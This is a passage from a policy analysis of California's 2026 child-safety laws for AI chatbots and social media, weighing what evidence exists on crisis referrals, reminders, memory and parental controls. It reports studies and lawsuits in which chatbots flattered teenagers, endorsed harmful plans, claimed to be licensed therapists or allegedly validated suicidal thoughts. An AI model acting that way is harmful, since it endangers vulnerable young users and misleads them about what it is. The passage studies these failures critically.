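| Push notifications | Off during specified hours | Off at all times |

Startups had objected to the cost of audits, and the exemption until 2032 largely addresses that objection. Lawmakers also dropped an annual public report by the attorney general and a process for giving researchers access to anonymized audit data. According to successive digests on CalMatters Digital Democracy (2026), a late draft imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot does not pose an unreasonable risk of harm to minors, but lawmakers removed it before the final vote.

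OpenAI supported the bill in an August 28 letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), endorsing the age checks, risk assessments, independent audits and advertising limits, and saying that "continued study" could improve key provisions. Ten days earlier, the company had launched ChatGPT for Teens, which already had many of the required features, including break reminders, parental controls and a rule against romantic engagement. OpenAI described memory as integral to a safe experience for teenagers aged 13 to 17 because it helps ChatGPT detect concerning patterns, but the law's exception for memory by default begins only at 16.

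Gizmodo reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reached out to Newsom before the bill passed. It was unclear whether this affected the bill's text, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly in the week before the vote.

Business groups also made Shekhovtsova's argument about evidence months before the Reason Foundation published it. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce urged lawmakers to take "a longer view" and learn from SB 243 first, though it wrongly gave July 2027 as that law's start date. TechNet wrote that there was "no empirical record" on whether SB 243 was working. Lawmakers went ahead anyway and repealed SB 243's rules for minors from January 2027, which limits those rules to one year of operation.

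## Could anyone know by 2026 whether SB 243 works?

Nobody could have known by September 2026 whether SB 243 had made children safer, so Shekhovtsova is right on the main factual point. The law had been in force for a little over eight months when Newsom signed Adam's Law, and the first reports that SB 243 requires were still almost ten months away. Even if lawmakers had waited for those reports, they would have learned how many crisis referrals each company issued but very little about the law's effect on children.

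Lawmakers began revising SB 243 almost as soon as it took effect. CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026) lists a version of that bill dated January 5, four days after SB 243 came into force. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, SB 300 would have tightened SB 243's rule on sexual content for minors. SB 300 stalled in August, but by then SB 1119, introduced on February 17 according to LegiScan, was close to passing.

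| Date | Change in the law | Information due |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2026 | SB 243's duties toward users begin | Operators' crisis protocols, on their websites |
| February 17, 2026 | Padilla introduces SB 1119 | None |
| September 10, 2026 | Newsom signs SB 1119 as Adam's Law | None |
| January 1, 2027 | SB 243's rules for known minors end | None |
| July 1, 2027 | Most of Adam's Law begins | First SB 243 reports, covering 2026; operators' child safety policies |
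| January 1, 2028 | Deadline for the attorney general to open a complaint channel | Complaints, which the state need not publish |
| January 1, 2029 | First audits of large operators due | Short public summaries within 90 days of each audit report |
| January 1, 2032 | Audit exemption for smaller operators ends | Summaries for those operators too |

The first reports on the old law start on the same day as the new law's main duties, so they could not have influenced the new law's design. Some child safety advocates had objected to this delay from the start. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, called it "an unacceptably long wait," according to Wolffe's *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users* (2025). An earlier reporting date would have helped both Haworth, who wanted faster action, and Shekhovtsova, who wants more patience.

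### What the 2027 reports will contain

The enacted text of SB 243 requires each operator to report three things to the Office of Suicide Prevention every year:

- the number of crisis referrals it issued in the preceding calendar year;
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation by users;
- its protocols for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions.

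The report may contain only these items. The office must post data from it online, though the law sets no deadline for doing so.

The protocol descriptions show what a company intends its chatbot to do, and they could be fairly useful because a specialist could compare them with good clinical practice. The referral count is the only number in the report, and it combines users of all ages, so the state can't tell from it how many referrals went to children.

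If an operator reports 40,000 referrals for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027, the increase could mean that more of its users were suicidal, that its software became better at recognizing them, or that it started sending a referral after every worrying message instead of once per conversation. The company could also have gained users. If it grew from 10 million users to 20 million, referrals would have fallen from 4 to 3 per 1,000 users. The report doesn't include the number of users, so readers couldn't calculate this rate from it.

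Even a referral rate would not show whether anyone called the hotline or felt better afterward. A low rate could mean that a company's users are doing well or that its chatbot misses most warning signs.

SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the report may include only the listed items, and the results aren't among them. Companies will presumably hold much better data than the state receives.

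A 2025 analysis published by the California Legislature describes an earlier version of the bill that also required counts of the interactions in which an operator detected suicidal ideation and the times a chatbot itself started a discussion of suicide. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* describes a similar duty. The count of discussions started by the chatbot would have been especially valuable, because each one is potentially a failure of the product and not just a sign of a user's distress. With counts of both detections and referrals, the state could have estimated how often a detected crisis led to a referral. By the time of a later floor analysis, only the referral count and the protocols remained.

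Another bill would have restored some of this information. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) describes a proposal for annual reports, starting in 2028, on credible expressions of crisis and the pauses that chatbots would have to impose in response. The bill stalled in June 2026, when its author canceled the final committee hearing.

### One year of rules for minors

Adam's Law repeals SB 243's rules for minors, so researchers can observe those rules for only one year, 2026. The replacement rules start six months after the old ones end. In the enacted text on GovBuddy, the closing provisions contain findings about confidential audits, a severability clause and a statement about reimbursing local governments, but no transition clause to keep the old rules in force during the gap. The gap may well be a drafting oversight, since the June draft kept the old rules alongside the new ones.

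Researchers would probably learn little from the gap, even though they could compare California under SB 243's rules, then without them, and then under stricter ones. Companies may keep the old reminders during the gap, and AB 1043's age signals will start on the same day the old rules end. Researchers would therefore find it hard to explain any change in children's use of chatbots in early 2027.

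It is also unclear how many children the rules reached in 2026. They apply only to users a company knows are minors, and Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that this standard makes it easier for companies to claim they don't know who is a minor. A study that found no effect in 2026 might mean either that reminders and disclosures don't help or that few children received them.

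### What people could check in 2026

It is much easier to find out whether companies comply with SB 243 than whether the law works, and outsiders could check compliance without the state's reports. Operators have to publish their crisis protocols, so anyone can look for them. A researcher could also create an account with a stated age of 15, send a scripted message about suicide, and record whether a referral appears. Checking for the break reminder would take three hours of conversation.

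From tests like these, lawmakers could have learned by the spring of 2026 which large chatbots gave referrals reliably, and whether they missed indirect statements such as "I won't be around much longer." The tests would not have shown that the referrals prevented harm. But a crisis protocol that fails to recognize a crisis is not working, and tests can reveal that failure before health statistics are available.

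Public evidence about compliance with SB 243 seems thin so far. Lawsuits could add to it, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records. On August 13, 2026, the law firm Gibbs Mura (2026) announced a suit alleging that Character.AI's chatbots can cause or contribute to addiction, depression, self-harm and suicidal ideation in young users. These are allegations, and the firm is looking for more clients. Even a successful suit would not show whether SB 243 had changed the risk for children in general, because it would only establish what happened to particular children.

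Compliance also doesn't measure the law's effect, because some operators had crisis protocols before 2026 and would have kept them anyway. Tom Pickett, the chief executive of Headspace, which runs a mental health chatbot called Ebb, told Axios that the law might "raise the bar on others who maybe don't have the right protocols in place." If Pickett is right, most of the benefit would come from companies that had weak protections or none, and a study of the best-known chatbots could miss it.

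### Why suicide statistics can't settle it soon

Suicide is the most important outcome, but it is one of the hardest to use because it is rare. The California Department of Public Health's *Youth and Young Adult Suicide and Self-Harm Emergency Department Visits in California* reports 45 suicides among residents aged 10 to 14 in 2021 and 167 among those aged 15 to 19, a total of 212.

Suppose the underlying risk stays constant, so the expected number of deaths is N every year, and the deaths are independent. The actual count will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about √N. The difference between two years' counts varies more, because both counts vary, and its standard deviation is about √(2N). With N = 212, that is √424, or about 21 deaths. Roughly 95% of chance differences fall within two standard deviations, so a fall of fewer than about 41 deaths from one year to the next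 could easily be due to chance.

SB 243 would have to prevent 41 deaths in its first year, or 19% of all suicides at these ages, before a simple comparison could detect its effect. That is hardly plausible, since many of these suicides presumably have nothing to do with a chatbot.

Suppose the law prevents ten deaths a year, which would be an excellent result for a set of notices and referrals. Averaging over several years reduces random variation slowly, so researchers would need about 17 years of data from before the law and 17 from after it for the difference to exceed two standard deviations. Counting only minors would make the effect even harder to detect, because the 212 deaths include 18- and 19-year-olds, and random variation is larger relative to a smaller total.

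Emergency department visits for self-harm are far more common. The California Department of Public Health recorded more than 5,500 in 2021 for ages 10 to 14 and more than 9,400 for ages 15 to 19. With about 14,900 visits a year, by the same calculation, even a modest drop of more than roughly 345 visits, or 2.3%, would stand out from random variation.

But it might not stand out from everything else that affects teenagers. Girls aged 10 to 14 made 50% more such visits in 2021 than in 2018. Visits fell in 2020, probably because fewer people went to emergency departments during the first pandemic lockdown. Changes this large could easily hide the effect of a chatbot law or be mistaken for it.

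Youth suicides were also already declining before SB 243. LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, reported that the number of Californians aged 15 to 24 who died by suicide fell by 8% between 2021 and 2023. If SB 243 had taken effect in 2022, its supporters might have credited it with that decline, even though youth suicides fell by 11% nationwide over the same period.

The data also arrive late. In August 2026, the California Department of Public Health's *Youth Suicide and Homicide Deaths* dashboard covered 2010 to 2024. If that lag continues, the dashboard will first include deaths from 2026, SB 243's first year, between late 2027 and the summer of 2028.

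### What Adam's Law will add

Adam's Law will produce many more records than SB 243, but most will stay inside companies. Operators must document their risk assessments but do not have to publish them. By January 1, 2028, and every two years after that, they must also test whether representative samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features. Those tests could reveal a lot about whether parental controls work in ordinary homes, but the law requires operators to document only the related design decisions.

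Each operator that admits children must also let outsiders report incidents to it directly. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, the June draft would have let people see other reports made through the same channel. The final law doesn't include that. Complaints made through the attorney general's separate channel don't have to be published either. Complaints can expose an unexpected problem, but they are a poor measure of how common it is, because most people never file one.

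The audits come closest to testing effectiveness, but the public will see only a high-level summary, which an operator must post within 90 days of receiving the full report. The first summary for a large chatbot already on the market could therefore appear as late as spring 2029.

Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit rules, and AB 1405, a separate bill on registering AI auditors, determines which applies. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the bill became law on September 9, 2026, so the second version should apply. Unlike the first, it doesn't itself require auditors to describe their methods in the report, presumably because AB 1405 sets its own rules for auditors. If reports leave out the methods, audits will be harder to compare, since two companies could pass very different tests.

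Lawmakers dropped the attorney general's annual public report and researchers' access to audit data, both of which would have been especially useful for evaluating the law. The June draft also required risk assessments to consider "empirical data from actual use". The final law omits that phrase and calls for a summary of whatever evaluations the operator has carried out.

Adam's Law therefore has largely the same flaw as SB 243. It should give the state a better idea of what companies are doing, but it does not require anyone to measure whether children sleep better, harm themselves less or ask an adult for help more often. In 2029, a critic could make Shekhovtsova's complaint about the 2026 laws almost as fairly.

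### An evaluation that could answer the question

A good evaluation would start with repeated tests of the chatbots. Researchers could write several hundred conversations in which a simulated teenager expresses distress, openly in some and indirectly in others, and run them on each major chatbot every few months. Clinicians would rate the responses without knowing which company's chatbot produced them or when. Running the same tests from a state without a chatbot law would show whether companies treat Californians differently. If companies apply the same rules everywhere, researchers would have to compare results over time, but a 2025 baseline would be hard to reconstruct because companies keep replacing their models.

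Randomized trials could test whether particular safeguards change what children do. SB 243 requires a break reminder "at least every three hours", so an operator could lawfully remind some users it knows are minors every three hours and others every hour, then compare how long each group keeps chatting and how late at night they stop. No one should withhold crisis referrals from a control group, but an operator could give some children a hotline number and others a button that connects them to a counselor immediately, then count how many in each group reach one.

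Trials of this kind would need the operators' cooperation, independent ethical review, and follow-up surveys to measure outcomes outside the app. They would also have to be large. About 10% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had serious suicidal thoughts in 2024, according to national survey data reported by LAist. A trial would need about 13,500 teenagers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 9%. An academic team would struggle to recruit that many, but a company with millions of teenage users could do it fairly easily.

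Researchers could estimate the effect of the whole law by using several years of monthly data to compare the change in self-harm visits in California with the change in states that had no such law. If visits by minors fell by 6% in California and by 4% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be a fall of two percentage points. This method assumes that the states would otherwise have followed similar trends, which researchers can partly check using data from before 2026. It would work less well from 2027, when chatbot laws take effect in nine more states and leave fewer states for comparison.

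California could also improve its death records. A state system already combines death certificates with coroner, toxicology and police reports to record the circumstances of suicides. In 2021 it covered 31 of the state's 58 counties and 304 of the 550 suicides among people aged 10 to 24. Investigators found that about 19% of these young people had told another person about their suicidal thoughts or plans. If they also recorded whether the person had told a chatbot, and how it responded, the state would at least learn how often chatbots are involved in these deaths.

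The tests of chatbot responses would take weeks and the trials perhaps a year. If someone had started both when SB 243 took effect, California could have had useful evidence from both by early 2027. Neither SB 243 nor Adam's Law requires operators to take part in trials or share data with independent researchers.

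## What does research show about chatbots, children and safeguards?

In 2026, lawmakers had no data on SB 243's effects, but they did have research on children and chatbots in general. Since early 2025, researchers have learned a fair amount about whether chatbots harm children, but very little about whether the safeguards California requires would reduce the harm.

Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), researchers at the counseling service Crisis Text Line, wrote in their review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* that regulation was "largely proceeding ahead of the empirical evidence" on what safe conversations between chatbots and young people look like. Shekhovtsova makes a similar complaint, but the researchers also thought that recent deaths had underscored the need to regulate.

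### How many children confide in chatbots

Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. It found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once, and 52% used one at least a few times a month (Robb and Mann, 2025, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*).

The 72% figure includes teenagers who don't treat a chatbot as a friend. The survey counted ChatGPT if someone used it as a companion, and Robb told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers may have confused companions with chatbots in general. Only 33% of the teenagers used companions for social interaction or relationships. About 12% used them for emotional or mental health support, 9% as a friend and 8% for romance or flirting.

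A second survey supports the lower figures. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025. It found that 64% used chatbots, and that 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

Newer surveys tend to find more emotional use, partly because they ask broader questions:

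- In March 2026, 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had used it to discuss feelings or personal problems, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children.
- About 21% of 39,761 students in Ontario had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or relationships, according to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*.
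- Nearly two thirds of 5,500 American students aged 9 to 17 used chatbots both for schoolwork and for companionship or in times of stress, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), which reported on a survey by the JED Foundation, a mental health group.

These surveys can't show how quickly the habit is growing, because each asked different children a different question. But a team led by the RAND Corporation repeated its survey and found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice by November 2025, up from 13.1% a year earlier, according to AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026).

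The most popular chatbots have a minimum age of 13, but 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used one, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

Children who use AI more tend to be lonelier. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. The JED Foundation found that students who turn to AI in emotional distress report worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. But Kayla Anderson, the foundation's vice president of research, told NPR that the data can't show whether AI contributes to the distress or distressed students are more likely to turn to AI. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, said that preliminary data from other research suggest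 both.

Many young users have had bad experiences with chatbots, though usually not often. In the 2025 survey, 34% of companion users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, more than half of them only once or twice. In March 2026, 17% of children who used chatbots said that one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of them told a trusted adult.

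### Researchers posing as teenagers

Researchers can observe a chatbot's behavior more directly by pretending to be a child than by surveying children, whose answers depend on what they notice and are willing to report. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 popular chatbots, including 15 companion apps and 10 general assistants. An investigator played a teenager in three crises, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two pediatricians then rated the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced each one.

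| Share of conversations in which the chatbot | General assistants | Companion apps |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a clinically appropriate response | 83% | 22% |
| Recognized that the teenager needed more help | 90% | 40% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 73% | 11% |

If these results are typical, SB 243's crisis referral requirement would change little at the best general assistants but a lot at many companion apps. However, the study included only one conversation per chatbot for each crisis, so it can't show how much a chatbot's answers vary when different teenagers raise the same problem.

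Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, used a harder test. Clark, a psychiatrist, posed as three troubled teenagers and asked ten chatbots to endorse six bad ideas. The paper reports that the chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, about a third, but its tables add up to 20.

None of the ten chatbots supported a boy's wish to try cocaine, but nine supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month and talk only to her AI friends. Some praised the plan as "mature" or "bold". The chatbots seemed more likely to support a bad idea when it sounded like self-care than when it involved an obvious danger.

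Three chatbots also endorsed the girl's wish to join her AI friends "in eternity," apparently without detecting the reference to suicide, so a crisis protocol would not have helped. Four of the chatbots prompted Clark to confirm that he was an adult when he signed up, then readily talked with characters who said they were 14, 15 and 16.

The largest test had a more alarming result but is harder to interpret. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, sent ChatGPT prompts written for fictional 13-year-olds and classified 638 of 1,200 responses (53%) as harmful. According to Altiorem's *Fake friend*, a summary of the group's report, those responses came through the interface developers use to connect their software to the model. They may not reflect what a child with a teen account would have seen. OpenAI said it was still refining how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations,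 CBS News reported.

Prompts about eating disorders had the highest rate of harmful replies in that test, at 66%. But *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* tested two chatbots with questions about eating, weight and appearance, and found that they often discouraged drastic action. When a fictional teenager repeatedly asked how to lose weight quickly, they responded with sympathy and then explained why they didn't recommend it. The results may differ because the teams worded their questions differently or defined harm differently.

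The products also change faster than researchers can publish. In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) found that chatbots' responses to suicidal thoughts had improved significantly, but that they still consistently missed warning signs of other conditions, such as eating disorders and psychosis. According to Education Week, Meta replied that the tests predated important updates, an objection that companies can almost always raise and that is sometimes correct.

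A review by Zuromski and colleagues found that most studies send a chatbot one prepared message and rate one reply, while real adolescents tend to hint, change the subject and reveal a problem gradually. Chatbots do worse under those conditions, so single-message tests may well make them look safer than they are. None of the studies in the review examined real conversations between young people and chatbots. These tests also can't show how often a child receives a dangerous reply and acts on it.

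### Adam Raine and the limits of a single case

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, their complaint alleges that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking help from his family and gave him extensive advice on methods. The complaint also quotes what it presents as their last exchange, in which ChatGPT told Adam it knew what he was asking about and kept answering. If the quotation is accurate and complete, ChatGPT detected the danger but still did not respond safely.

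These are allegations from a complaint, which is written to include the passages that best support the family's case. In its November 2025 response to the suit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. The chat records can largely establish what ChatGPT wrote, but they alone can't show whether Adam would have lived without it.

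Other families have made similar claims. The committee's analysis lists the deaths of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who used Character.AI, and of a 17-year-old in Georgia who had confided in ChatGPT. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about reports from parents. In one reported case, a chatbot told a child to stop taking prescribed psychiatric medication and explained how to hide this from their parents.

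Cases like these can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is. They can sometimes also show how the failure develops over months, which a short test can't do. Even if chatbots had no effect on suicide, about 64 of every 100 American teenagers who died by suicide would have used one, because about 64% of American teenagers do. A history of chatbot use is therefore weak evidence on its own that a chatbot contributed to a death, and the content of the conversations matters much more.

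Lawsuits don't give a reliable minimum or maximum either. Lawyers choose the strongest cases, and some of those may fail in court. Other cases may never be discovered, because a parent may not think to look through a child's chats. In the RAND-led survey, 63% of the young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody.

The companies can best estimate how often such conversations happen. OpenAI's data suggest that roughly 560,000 users may show signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania in a given week, according to the Assembly committee. That figure covers users of all ages and doesn't show whether ChatGPT made any of them worse.

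### Loneliness and benefits over time

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months to find out whether chatbots make people lonelier. When people used social chatbots more, they later reported more emotional isolation, measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

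The researchers called their analysis exploratory and urged caution, and it covered only adults. Teenagers are still learning how to make and keep friends, so a chatbot could do them more harm than it does adults by replacing that practice, or more good by giving shy teenagers somewhere to rehearse. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young people over time to see how chatbots affect their suicide risk or willingness to seek help.

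Many young people believe that chatbots help them. Among those in the RAND-led survey who sought mental health advice from a chatbot, 91.7% rated the advice somewhat or very helpful. In a survey by Myers and colleagues, 65% of adolescents believed that AI had helped them or a friend, and 9% reported harmful experiences. In the 2025 Common Sense Media survey, 39% of companion users had practiced a social skill with a companion and then used it in real life, most often starting a conversation.

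Users' ratings are a poor guide to the quality of advice, though, because people like agreement. The RAND-led team warned that the high ratings may partly reflect chatbots' tendency to affirm whatever the user says. The girl in Clark's test, for example, would presumably have rated the nine chatbots that supported her isolation as very helpful.

Adults who use companion chatbots have reported that the conversations make them less lonely because they feel heard. The evidence for teenagers is weaker. Robb and Mann asked teenage users for up to three reasons why they used a companion, and fewer than one in ten chose feeling less lonely.

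Most teenagers who use AI companions don't seem to be replacing their friends with them. In the same survey, 80% of companion users spent more time with friends than with companions, and only 6% spent less. A larger Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people around the world found that 33% had an AI companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Even if everyone without such a friendship had a companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have a strong in-person friendship. These findings are reassuring about the typical user, but a safety law is mostly concerned with users who are not typical.

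### Crisis referrals

None of the studies described so far compared children who had one of California's safeguards with similar children who didn't. Some still bear on whether a safeguard is likely to work, and the crisis referral has the most relevant evidence.

Brewster and colleagues found that general assistants usually give referrals but companion apps often don't. Zuromski and colleagues describe a test of 29 chatbots in which most offered emergency resources but often couldn't give accurate information about them.

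Zuromski and colleagues found no research on whether young people use the services that chatbots recommend, or what happens to them if they do. The closest evidence comes from interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported using a crisis line despite referrals, and some found the referral itself distressing. Adolescents may respond differently.

If SB 243 raised a companion app's referral rate from 11% to 73%, the rate for general assistants, 62 more of every 100 teenagers who disclosed a crisis would see a referral. About three more would reach a counselor if one in 20 of those 62 used the referral, and 31 more would if half did. The share who would use it is unknown, and the law's effect depends at least as much on that share as on whether companies comply.

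Text-based crisis services with human counselors appear to reduce distress in the short term, according to Zuromski and colleagues, but there isn't enough evidence that they reduce suicidal thoughts or behavior. The researchers work for one of these services, so they had little reason to understate its benefits.

Adam's Law lets operators offer a direct connection to a crisis line when a threat is imminent. This is a sensible idea, because a frightened child has less to do than if given a phone number. But Zuromski and colleagues also found no research on whether more active connections work better for young people.

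### Reminders that the chatbot is AI

The evidence on reminders that a chatbot isn't a person is indirect. Research quoted by the Assembly committee suggests that users often know this and still find the relationship emotionally meaningful, whereas reminders would help most if children became attached because they mistook chatbots for people. Minnesota's attorney general concluded that the products' design conveys a misleading sense of humanness despite reminders that they are not real. Neither source measured how reminders affect children.

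A disclosure could still correct a specific false belief. Three of the chatbots in Clark's test presented themselves as licensed therapists, and a teenager who believed them might trust their advice far too much. A rule against such claims addresses this more directly than a notice every few hours.

### Breaks and time limits

The case for break reminders and time limits comes largely from research on phones and social media. That research may not apply well to chatbots, because a child who stops chatting, unlike one who stops scrolling through videos, may be leaving the only "person" who knows about a problem.

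Surveys of chatbot use suggest that the limits would mostly affect unusually heavy users. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that children who had used AI the previous day spent about an hour on it, so a typical user would not see SB 243's three-hour reminder or reach the two-hour daily limit in Adam's Law. Heavy users may also find the limits hardest to accept. In the March 2026 survey, 42% of daily users said it would be somewhat or very hard to go without AI for a month, compared with 20% of all AI users.

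Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which unsafe content increased as a conversation with a chatbot went on, which supports the one-hour limit on a single session. Ending the session might interrupt that increase, provided the child's next session starts a new conversation. But the study measured the length of conversations in messages and was not about children, so it can't show whether one hour is the right limit.

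### Memory

Turning off memory could reduce harm or increase it. In a paper quoted by the Assembly committee, researchers from three British universities argue that a chatbot can reinforce a vulnerable user's beliefs, which then shape its later answers, and that growing personalization may make this worse. A chatbot that starts afresh each day has less material for such a loop. However, the paper offers a theory of how people and chatbots interact and does not test the effect of turning off memory.

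But a chatbot without memory might miss a crisis that develops over several days. Chatbots already struggle when warning signs are spread across several messages in one conversation, and a teenager may mention a breakup on Monday and giving away possessions on Thursday. The exception that lets operators keep information needed for a child's safety could solve this problem if they use it well. A fair test would compare the same series of conversations with memory on, with memory off, and with only safety information retained.

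### Parental controls

The evidence that parents lack information is stronger than the evidence that controls would help their children. In the Pew survey, about half of parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 44% of children said no parent had talked to them about using AI safely. Parents who don't know their child uses a chatbot are unlikely to set up a linked account.

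Alerts to parents could help some of the young people who tell nobody. They could also discourage a teenager from telling the chatbot anything, or put a child at risk if the parent is the source of the danger. Adam's Law makes an exception for such cases, but the operator has to recognize them. Zuromski and colleagues found that research had not adequately addressed how a chatbot should encourage a young person to confide in a parent, or how to tell when involving the parent would be unsafe.

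### Flattery and simulated affection

The rules against excessive praise and simulated romance have somewhat better support, because experimenters can vary a chatbot's style directly. The Assembly committee cites a 2026 study by Stanford computer scientists, who found that AI answers validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than people's answers did. After one conversation with a flattering chatbot, participants were less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were right. In other research, people who talked for a week with a warm, relational chatbot felt a stronger bond with it than people whose chatbot lacked that style.

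These experiments were not studies of children, and feeling attached to a chatbot isn't necessarily harmful. But they show that a company's design choices can change how users feel and behave, which the surveys could not establish. Such a rule might prevent the kind of approval Clark found in nine chatbots.

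## What do the social media laws change, and what do studies of such limits show?

Researchers have studied social media much longer than chatbots, so California's lawmakers had more evidence when they tightened the rules on feeds. SB 976 lets parents consent to a personalized feed. AB 1709 rules out addictive features for children under 16 even if their parents consent, but SB 976's consent rule still covers 16- and 17-year-olds.

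Meta, Google and TikTok sued in early November to block AB 1709 on free speech grounds (Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*). As of November 24, the law was still due to take effect on January 1, 2027 (Alajaji, 2026, *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*).

### The features that go and the ones that stay

The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1709* (2026), lists only two addictive features, addictive feeds and autoplay. It defines an addictive feed almost exactly as SB 976 does, but it does not define autoplay. The attorney general can add other features by regulation.

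News reports, including Lecher's, also list infinite scroll. The law's findings mention infinite scroll and notifications, but its list of addictive features includes neither. An April draft named both as examples, according to the California Legislature.

Endless scrolling will remain legal for a 14-year-old as long as the feed isn't personalized, unless the attorney general adds it to the restricted features. On TikTok, for example, the child would lose the videos that the app chooses based on viewing history. The child could still follow creators and scroll through their posts, search for a topic, and probably browse a list of popular videos that is the same for everyone. The child would presumably have to tap each video to play it.

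A covered platform is any website or app that offers an addictive feature as a significant part of its service. The definition excludes feeds that exist mainly for cloud storage and services whose users interact only through sales or reviews. A platform must check a person's age before giving them an addictive feature. It must use AB 1043's device signal or, if that doesn't work, the method SB 976 requires.

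A platform must also take "reasonable measures" to ensure that users under 16 don't get these features. On a plain reading, this is an extra duty, and meeting it doesn't excuse a platform that provides the features anyway. But the penalties apply only to knowing violations (up to $50,000 per affected minor) and negligent ones (up to $25,000). So a platform that gave a child a personalized feed despite a careful age check would probably owe no penalty.

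The maximum penalty for negligence is five times the one in Adam's Law. A platform that negligently left personalized feeds on for 10,000 California children could owe $250 million. Only the attorney general and local prosecutors can bring a case, and the court must consider the platform's size and its good-faith efforts to comply.

AB 1709 also creates an e-Safety Advisory Commission of seven unpaid experts, four of whom the governor appoints. It can advise the state on how well age assurance works, how design features affect young people's health, and how age restrictions affect different groups, including isolated LGBTQ+ teenagers. It must report every year on its activities and recommend changes to the law. But it cannot demand data from platforms and does not have to measure outcomes, so its reports may not help much in judging whether AB 1709 works.

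### From banning accounts to banning features

AB 1709 began as a minimum age for social media. The version before the California Assembly in April would have barred children under 16 from having accounts on platforms with addictive feeds. Without an account, a child can't post, follow friends or send messages. In its analysis, an Assembly committee nevertheless presented the ban as a limited step, because the draft prohibited only a personalized account.

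The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, wanted that part changed. In a June letter, EPIC (2026) warned that a ban on accounts would probably not achieve its purpose and that courts would probably strike it down. The bill's author, Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, agreed to amendments that the Senate Judiciary Committee described as giving children more chances "to experience the best of social media".

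The enacted law no longer sets a minimum age for social media, but traces of the ban remain. Its findings still call a minimum age "a reasonable and evidence-based measure". Platforms that don't offer a version without addictive features must also delete the accounts of users under 16, so a company can exclude these users instead of building that version.

Another law in the 2026 package, AB 2, exposes social media platforms to financial penalties when they harm children. An early version set damages at $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child, or three times the child's actual losses if that was more. AB 2 comes closer to regulating outcomes than AB 1709 because it leaves companies to decide which designs are safe. But a family would have to connect a particular child's injury to a platform's conduct, which is often very difficult.

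### Could anyone have judged SB 976 by 2026?

SB 976 has been in litigation for most of its existence. The Legislature set it to take effect on January 1, 2025, but NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, sued before that date. At the end of December 2024, federal judge Edward Davila blocked parts of the law but not its rules on feeds. The court then postponed the start to February 1, according to Hunton's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Addictive Social Media Feed Ban and Default Privacy Settings*.

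The feed rules didn't take effect then either. The Ninth Circuit appeals court blocked them while it considered the case and didn't lift the block until September 9, 2025, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025). In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), the court largely upheld Davila's decision but told him to extend his injunction to the provision on displaying "like" counts.

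The Ninth Circuit also held that NetChoice could not argue on behalf of individual members, because each company's algorithm works differently and a court would have to examine each one. Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately, but they also lost in August 2026.

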